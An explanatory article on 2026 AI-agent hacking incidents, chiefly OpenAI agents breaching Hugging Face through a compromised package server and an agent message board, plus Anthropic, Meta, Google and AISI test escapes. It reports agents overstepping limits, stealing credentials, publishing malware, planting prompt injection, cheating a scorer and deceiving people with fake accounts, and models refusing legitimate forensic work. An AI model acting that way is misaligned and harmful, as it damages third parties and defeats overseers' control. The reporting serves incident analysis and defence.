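# AI agent hacking incidents as a cybersecurity problem: what today's agents can do and how their developers could be held to account

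## What is an AI agent hacking incident?

An AI agent hacking incident occurs when an AI agent enters, or tries to enter, a computer system without the owner's permission. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that another program runs in a loop. That program carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results to it. In 2026, the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed such incidents, as did the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests companies' models. Most of the confirmed break-ins happened while testers were measuring how well the agents could hack.

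The definition leaves out much other misbehaviour. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), written for the Associated Press, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website with a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This action was unsanctioned, but it falls outside the definition because the form was open to the public and the agent did not break into anything.

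### How an agent works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). Engineers also call the scaffolding a harness. The model only produces text, while the harness opens files, runs programs and contacts other machines.

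In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the loop that connects the model and the harness. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task and a request for the next step. The model returns text proposing a step, and the harness tries to execute it. The harness then sends a new prompt that adds what happened. Because the model keeps no memory between prompts, each one has to include the whole task and everything relevant that has happened so far. The cycle can run for days without a person looking at any of the steps.

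Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find last year's sales figures. The model's first reply is an instruction to list the files in a shared folder, so the harness lists them and pastes the list into the next prompt. The model picks a file, and the harness reports that it needs a password. The model might then ask the worker for the password, or it might search the other folders for one and try whatever it finds. The harness can execute either option and both would advance the task, but the worker had only the first in mind.

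A chatbot's mistake produces a wrong sentence that a person reads before anything else happens, whereas an agent's harness acts on the mistake at once. If the model's text names a stranger's machine, the harness has a tool that can contact it, and nothing on the network blocks the connection, the harness sends real traffic to that machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) includes almost exactly this case. A made-up target company shared its name with a real website, and the test machine had an internet connection that nobody running the test knew about. Mistakes can also persist, because later steps build on earlier ones. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model concluded early on that the real internet was a simulation, and nothing it encountered afterwards changed that.

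### Why developers test agents at hacking

Tests before release measure a model's abilities and help its developer choose safeguards, according to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic began such tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises and has added others as its models improved. AISI runs such tests for the British government, partly to learn whether people could misuse a model for cyberattacks.

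The usual exercise is a capture-the-flag task, a format borrowed from the training of human specialists. The testers give the agent a fictional scenario and tell it that they have hidden a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine on the network. The agent has to break in and bring the flag back. The testers don't prescribe a method, and in Anthropic's tests the instructions put no limits on where the agent could look. This openness makes the exercise a fair measure of skill, but it also means that a right answer does not show how the agent got it. OpenAI's agents were working on a related kind of hacking test when they went to Hugging Face for the solutions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the model in effect cheated by hacking the place that held the answer key.

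Developers add safeguards to the models they release, such as filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions, and monitoring. Testers often switch these off, because a filter that stops hacking would make a capable model look harmless. How much they switch off varies. Anthropic ran its tests without the usual filters and monitoring but left the model's own safety training in place. OpenAI removed its filters and relied on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems and the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more permissive setup, in which the developers' cyber filters were disabled and internet access was deliberately allowed because a capable human attacker would have it too.

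When a model is tested with its safeguards off, safety depends almost entirely on containment. Anthropic accepts that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic and OpenAI both say the protections on their public products would have blocked or detected what happened. They may well be right, but each company is judging its own product.

### The security terms

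Agents get into systems by much the same routes as human intruders, and most of the vocabulary is older than they are.

A *credential* is a password, token or key that proves to a system who is asking for access. It works like a hotel key card, which opens the door for whoever holds it, even a thief. Several of the 2026 intrusions used credentials that somebody had left in public view.

Other intrusions exploit flaws in software. Normally the maker learns of a flaw and issues a patch, an update that fixes it, and only people who have not installed the patch remain at risk. A *zero-day* is a flaw that someone exploits before the maker knows about it, so no patch exists yet.

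A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through software or services they already trust, so tampering with one product can reach everyone who uses it. In the most serious of the AISI cases, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project that other people use.

*Prompt injection* is text that an attacker plants where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. An agent that sorts a company's email might open a message containing the line "forward the customer list to this address", and send the list. A human clerk would recognise that a stranger had written the line, but language models have no dependable way to do this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently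 confusable deputy", meaning a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers.

After getting into one system, an intruder usually wants to use that access to reach others connected to it. This is called *lateral movement*. Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, compares the inside of many networks to an open-plan office, where a visitor who gets past reception can walk up to any desk.

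Two old defences limit how far an intruder gets. *Least privilege*, as NCSC's *Network security fundamentals* defines it, means that users and systems have access only to the resources they need for their job. *Network segmentation* means breaking a network into smaller ones and controlling what passes between them, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. The Irish health service lacked both defences when it was attacked in 2021. The guide *Network segmentation*, written for health and care organisations, quotes a report on the attack which found that the national network was "primarily an unsegmented (or undivided) network". This, together with a complicated set of administrators' permissions, let the attacker into systems across many organisations.

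### Three kinds of incident

News coverage tends to use "AI hacking" for three situations that differ in who, if anyone, meant to do harm.

Sometimes an agent exceeds its task without any outside attacker being involved. The people running it want something legitimate, such as a test result, and the agent enters an off-limits system to try to get it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files these cases on his weblog under "accidental cyberattacks", a fair name if "accidental" describes only the people and leaves open how to judge the agent. These cases are the main subject here. They were foreseeable, and NIST's request, published six months before the Hugging Face break-in, listed the risk that a model nobody had tampered with might still threaten other people's systems through its own behaviour.

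In other cases, the intruder is a person who uses an agent to attack, and the agent does what that person wants. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), someone used an almost fully autonomous agent to attack the AI company Perplexity in late October and early November, looking for credentials to cloud and AI services. The attack on Perplexity failed after two weeks.

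Reports of attacks like this are becoming more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally, lists 177 attacks for 2026 up to 17 November in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. In 79 of these, the AI carried out attack work with some autonomy, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 and none of 27 in 2024. Some of the rise may come from closer attention, since the tally counts reports. In most of the tally's 289 cases since 2023, AI only assisted a human.

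Finally, an outsider can hijack someone else's agent, usually by prompt injection. The attacker may not need to steal a password, because the agent already has its owner's credentials and permissions. Researchers at NIST have demonstrated this risk. When an agent is hijacked, the organisation running it is both a victim and the apparent source of the attack.

A single event can fall into more than one of these categories. During the AISI tests, an agent that had already gone beyond its task also tried to hijack other agents by planting instructions for them to pick up.

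### The main incidents of 2026

The dates below are when each case became public, often weeks or months after the events. The source is Ortutay's chronology unless otherwise noted.

- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face; its later technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses that its models entered the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April.
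- 5 August: Meta discloses that one of its models reached the internet during a test and hacked another company.
- By 6 August: AISI reports 19 unsanctioned actions by agents it was testing between 25 and 28 July.
- 18 September: Google confirms that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, using guessed or exposed passwords.
- 24 September: Australia's prime minister reveals that an OpenAI agent infiltrated a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June.
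- 25 September: Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reports a failed attempt on a US Education Department website by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's.
- 28 September: Transluce reports failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada in May and June, without confidently attributing them to OpenAI.
- 3 December: The Hacker News reports the failed attack on Perplexity and related attacks that obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

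The cases involve several companies but are not fully independent. A single contractor, the security startup Irregular, was running the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models got out, and Irregular said that the Meta episode involved the same test-environment issue Anthropic had disclosed a week before. The list is certainly incomplete. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in late September, but nobody has published how many of those were break-ins.

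### Two views of the incidents

The security view is that these incidents are failures of ordinary computer security by identifiable organisations, which should be held accountable for them as any other organisation would be. A security executive quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* called them "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion".

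People who take the alignment view, named after the effort to make models behave as their makers intend, argue that the incidents also show models pursuing tasks in ways their makers did not want, and that security controls alone will not fix this. They cite findings such as AISI's that an agent tried to deceive real people without being instructed to. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), places several of the cases on a scale of loss-of-control risk.

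## How did OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026 through a chain of weaknesses at both companies. They got onto the internet through a server that OpenAI had put inside its test environment. They then logged in to Hugging Face with tokens that users had left in public view, and took over servers there by uploading datasets that the servers processed unsafely. Overly broad permissions let them spread from those servers to other parts of Hugging Face.

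Both companies have described the events in detail. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which gave a technical timeline, on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, after outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had helped check the main findings.

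### The package server inside the sandbox

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct internet access. But programmers build most software from ready-made components, called packages, which they download from public registries, and an agent that can't install packages can't do much. OpenAI therefore ran a copy of Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog, inside its research environment to fetch packages from the internet and pass them to the agents.

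This arrangement relied heavily on one server, Artifactory, which could communicate with both the agents and the outside world. Any flaw that let an agent choose what Artifactory fetched would undo the isolation. Many agents also shared a credential for the server, so one agent could read what another had written there.

### Messages between agents in May

The incident began during training on 8 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that referred to documents on Google Drive. The agent could not open the documents because it had no internet access, though OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. It tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material on its behalf, a type of attack called server-side request forgery. The attempt failed, but the agent happened to write a file to the server in the process.

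Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file that its task required. It left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to be working separately. The shared credential already let them read and write files, so they did not need a software flaw to do this.

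By 26 May, the request forgery worked. Agents reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and several cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these observations among the warnings the company failed to act on.

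It is not entirely clear which model was responsible at this stage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, attributes the 26 May exploit to a model later involved in the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026), drawing on the same talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June. That model had access to Artifactory and could benefit from messages that earlier models had left.

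Agents had already used Hugging Face accounts in May. Some training tasks gave agents limited internet access through a separate web cache. On 13 May, an agent with this access looked for the missing protein file using a token that a Hugging Face user had publicly exposed. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July incident.

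In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported outside researchers' findings that agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities in May. According to 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had taken over two accounts from 13 May and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers thought the agents might be looking for a way in, but saw no evidence that they had found one. OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the events of 13 May. That report mentions the exposed token and the search for a file, but not the malformed files.

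### The compromise of Artifactory, 26 June to 7 July

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a zero-day in an old part of Artifactory that renewed access tokens. They used it to turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's, then created administrator accounts for themselves. By 29 June, they could run their own commands on the server.

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents almost immediately. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open connections on the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

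The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that somebody had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

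OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see the significance of the messages between agents at this time. An internal team had noticed the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified it, so people at OpenAI knew important facts before the tests restarted that those leading the response did not. OpenAI says some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

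### Back onto the internet, 8 to 10 July

The repairs held for less than two days. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents used Artifactory to reach a public bug-tracking page on an outside website. That afternoon they started a new message board, this time writing their messages in folder names.

The next day, an agent took control of the virtual machine surrounding its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent bypassed them by exploiting Artifactory again. Blocking direct connections was of little use while an agent could still make a trusted service connect on its behalf.

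OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that could not be solved.

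The agents also needed somewhere outside OpenAI to work from. On 9 July they found a service connected with CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying the customer had published an unauthenticated endpoint, so anyone on the internet could run code there without logging in. The agents took full control of the customer's container and used it as a base.

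On the same day, the agents got storage space by using a credential from an old leak in a public archive. It gave them access to an account at another service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and they used the account to store stolen credentials and attack files. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on the site, each with permission to upload and change material. The agent posted them on the message board, which meant the other agents didn't have to find their own.

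### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

The agents broke in through Hugging Face's workers, the production machines that automatically process datasets uploaded by users. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return the contents of its own private files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Other agents reproduced the technique.

This first flaw disclosed secrets but did not let the agents run code. About eleven and a half hours later, an agent exploited a second flaw in the same processing system, where a worker executed text in a dataset's settings as code. This let agents run their own commands inside Hugging Face. One of them built a small remote-control program and installed it on more workers. The program used the site's ordinary features to exchange instructions and results with the agents through a public dataset.

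Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers had more permissions than they needed. An agent used a compromised worker's permissions to obtain *root* access, or full control, on the underlying machine. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's account to read a secret belonging to the company's access-management tool, which listed about 54 destinations. The newsletter tl;dr sec, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, describes a misconfigured internal connector that relied on a single shared credential. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one worker to administrator-level access in Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system.

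Over 11 and 12 July, they also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services, internal messaging and private staff network. Late on 12 July, they used the staff network credentials to connect the Modal customer's container to that network, which got them past the controls protecting the company's source code. Early on 13 July, they downloaded four private code repositories. An agent also modified a private repository and submitted the change as a draft, which set off an automated process that contacted an outside address. The draft never became part of the company's software.

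*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face thinks a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. The agents' speed stood out to its staff. They concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", since an agent can test many more routes and replace the failed ones immediately. This fits Forlini's (2026) report for the magazine Fortune, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that most of the agents' actions led nowhere, but they took enough of them to find a path anyway.

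### How far they got

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production workers and gained root access to at least one production machine. They had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and created a highly privileged process in another. They also read production credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The count starts on 9 July, before any agent had got into the company's systems, though it is often given as the size of the attack on the company. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put roughly 12,700 of the actions on the last three days, including 7,677 on 11 July. The total includes only actions that investigators could reconstruct from logs the agents left on their outside base, so it may leave some out.

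The agents did much less harm to customers than this access would have allowed. According to the summary of the company's timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they accessed the contents of only five customer datasets. The names and files of all five suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches. Hugging Face also checked the software it distributes and found it clean, so the intrusion did not become a supply-chain attack on its users.

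The agents also seem to have been fairly careful. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who wrote the timeline, told Forlini that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This is reassuring about the agents' aims but less so about Hugging Face's defences, since anyone else with the same credentials could have left the setting off.

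The agents accessed four accounts, each on a different outside service, according to an update to OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the remaining two. They also passed requests and results through public tools, such as text-sharing sites and screenshot services, without breaking into them. Modal's own platform remained secure. Hugging Face revised its timeline on 29 July to make this clear, after reports that the agents had accessed Modal's systems.

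The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted test program in Artifactory's store with a tampered version, in an attempted supply-chain attack on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. On 13 July, agents used another zero-day to take over the rebuilt Artifactory and steal the key it used to sign administrators' credentials. On 19 July, agents exploited a recently published flaw in the Linux operating system to take control of a machine. They then moved into part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, a different internal model found the stolen signing key where earlier agents had left it and used it to make itself an administrator.

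JFrog has since fixed the flaws in Artifactory. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* lists nine, eight of them credited to OpenAI researchers. The agents may not have used all nine in the attack, because OpenAI also reported vulnerabilities that its models found during the later review.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed that something was wrong. SANS's *SEC536* notes that each of the agents' early probes, on its own, fell below the threshold for escalation. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", so the agents had probably been inside for the whole weekend. As part of its repairs, it set up alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the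 previous system had been too slow.

Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Its internal investigation started separately at about midday on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts. The agents' activity inside OpenAI had triggered the alert. Responders linked that activity to ExploitGym and began shutting down the tests that evening, but they had not yet connected it to Hugging Face.

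OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection on 20 July, more or less by accident. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files saved from the Organization 1 account and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. The next day, OpenAI publicly named its models as the source of the break-in.

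OpenAI's announcement said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is true of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI recognised its part in that attack only after comparing evidence.

### Investigating with models that refused

Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack because reading thousands of machine-generated actions by hand would have taken days. It first tried commercial models that run on their developers' computers, but the models' safety filters blocked the large amounts of real attack code it had to send. The filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Forlini identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

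The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. With its help they finished in hours and deciphered most of the agents' encrypted material. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

The defenders faced the full safeguards, while the attacking agents ran with reduced ones. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety filters. It advised other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work.

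### Corrections and disagreements

Later evidence changed several claims in the companies' first statements. OpenAI initially described the more capable of the two models as a "pre-release model", which made it sound like an upcoming product. A week later, the company said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. This prototype carried out most of the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on sale to the public, although the agents in the test used it with reduced safeguards. It played a smaller part, though one of its agents also ran code on a Hugging Face worker.

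The reported number of attackers also changed. Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single agent. After the Black Hat talk, noze pointed out that neither company's technical documents had mentioned the channel through which separate test runs communicated. Hugging Face would have had difficulty distinguishing hundreds of agents sharing tools and credentials from one very busy agent.

Accounts differ on whether the agents got into Hugging Face's main database. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July said that the agents had obtained test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database". Hugging Face's timeline describes access to five datasets, which are files that customers store on the platform. OpenAI's August report is closer to Hugging Face's account. It says that agents obtained database passwords, mapped the production databases and read limited results from a database belonging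 to the dataset service. The benchmark material it describes came from private datasets and archives. "Production database" was probably a loose description of those datasets and archives, and the later accounts deserve more trust because they are more detailed.

The sources also disagree about what the agents wanted. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags they were supposed to capture, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

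Wijk and colleagues have better evidence of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had to infer it from the agents' commands and the files they opened, whereas the three researchers had more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their text, but they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and the same private files could have served both purposes.

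## What have other developers and testers disclosed?

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and other developers and testers then disclosed incidents too. Most of these cases were much simpler than the attack on Hugging Face. Testers had left an internet connection open, by mistake in the tests of Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models and on purpose in AISI's tests, so the agents did not have to escape from a sandbox. Where agents got into real systems, they mostly used exposed or weak passwords and basic flaws in websites. Meanwhile, outside researchers kept finding more activity by OpenAI's agents.

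### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, each a single attempt by an agent at a test task, in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It saw signs of trouble the same day and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. In four of them Claude had attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. It got in touch with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

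The search missed some transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its hacking tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review turned up no other case as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular built. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had a live connection. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

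In one scenario, the model played a malicious employee trying to get into the database of a made-up company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in its September follow-up that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

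In all four runs, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but continued the attack. It treated the company as part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the transcripts with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its simulated environment that told new developers to install a certain software package. No package by that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model reasoned that if it published a malicious package under that name, its target would install it.

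The model spent most of the session getting a PyPI account. It needed an email address and treated a phone number as a requirement for getting one, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. It had reached the real internet by about its 30th action but did not publish the package until about its 1,400th.

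PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. Even so, one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. When the session timed out, the model was preparing another malicious package.

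When Mythos 5 encountered PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet" and that a real upload would not be okay. One step later, it concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the systems gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic tested how reasonable this was by showing the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In replays of the incident, stronger hints made the model more likely to state that the target might be real, but did not clearly change what it did. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that the machine was on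 the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of replays.

An internal research model was working on its assigned target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model searched for it and ended up on the internet, which, after long deliberation, it concluded was a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed the neighbouring machines were other contestants' exercises. It then broke into one company's application using credentials from an exposed debugging page and SQL injection (entering database commands in a field meant for ordinary input).

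In one of Anthropic's three cases, the model downloaded files and installed a remote-control script before it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reported that this model chose not to pursue an attack, which is too generous given what it had already done.

Anthropic at first took the stop as a hopeful sign because this was the newest of the three models, but its later replays weaken that reading. When restarted from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. In another set of replays, Anthropic gave the model permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time soon after finding its target gone.

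**Failed attempts to abort a task.** Infosecurity Magazine quotes Anthropic's description of the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times.

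The model then started exploring and found the same route to the internet that the research model would later use. It reached a third party's machine, writing that it believed the machine was part of the exercise. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to get into, and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model reached its text limit.

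Anthropic has revised its explanation of these cases. In July it called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, largely because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly, although it found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide their actions. The revision deserves some weight because the earlier explanation was more favorable to Anthropic.

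### Other models in the same tests

Irregular ran similar tests for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a basic flaw in a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. The model then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

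Meta's disclosure came a day later and contained much less information. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta explained that a model instructed to hack a fictitious company instead broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service".

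Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of her unnamed sources said that it had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards. The office had to rely on press reports for the details of the attack.

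Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), which draws on Google's statement and Wall Street Journal reporting, the model got into one system by repeatedly guessing passwords. In two other runs, it found credentials left in public code repositories. Google said that Gemini stopped each time once it determined that the system belonged to a real company, that it did no damage, and that this was not a case of misalignment. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information. If this is right, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7, but it still broke in before checking whose system it was.

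*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing firm Irregular, explains that different models attacked the same real website, whose name the firm had accidentally reused. The firm had checked the name beforehand but missed the site because it was obscure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta may therefore be describing attacks on a single victim, and adding up the companies that each developer mentions could count it more than once.

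However, Irregular goes too far when it traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", which fits only the confusion over the name. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and the malicious package and the vanished target had nothing to do with a reused name. The common factor was the open internet connection. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

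### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

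AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by one agent, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

The agent began that effort because it mistakenly concluded that infecting a real programmer's software would give it control of a machine in the exercise. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent had noticed a domain name in its test machine's records and then found the programmer, whose email address used the same domain.

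The programmer maintained a project called myNetwork on GitHub, a site where people develop software in public. The agent opened an account and submitted a pull request, or proposed code change, that looked like a fix for a crash but contained malware. It also hid a prompt injection aimed at AI coding assistants in a message about another of the programmer's projects. It emailed the programmer and another developer under false identities, and some of the emails included malicious downloads.

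Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent edited its code to look harmless and argued with him. It then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a user who had reviewed the change independently. It planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the two accounts would not look coordinated, according to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report.

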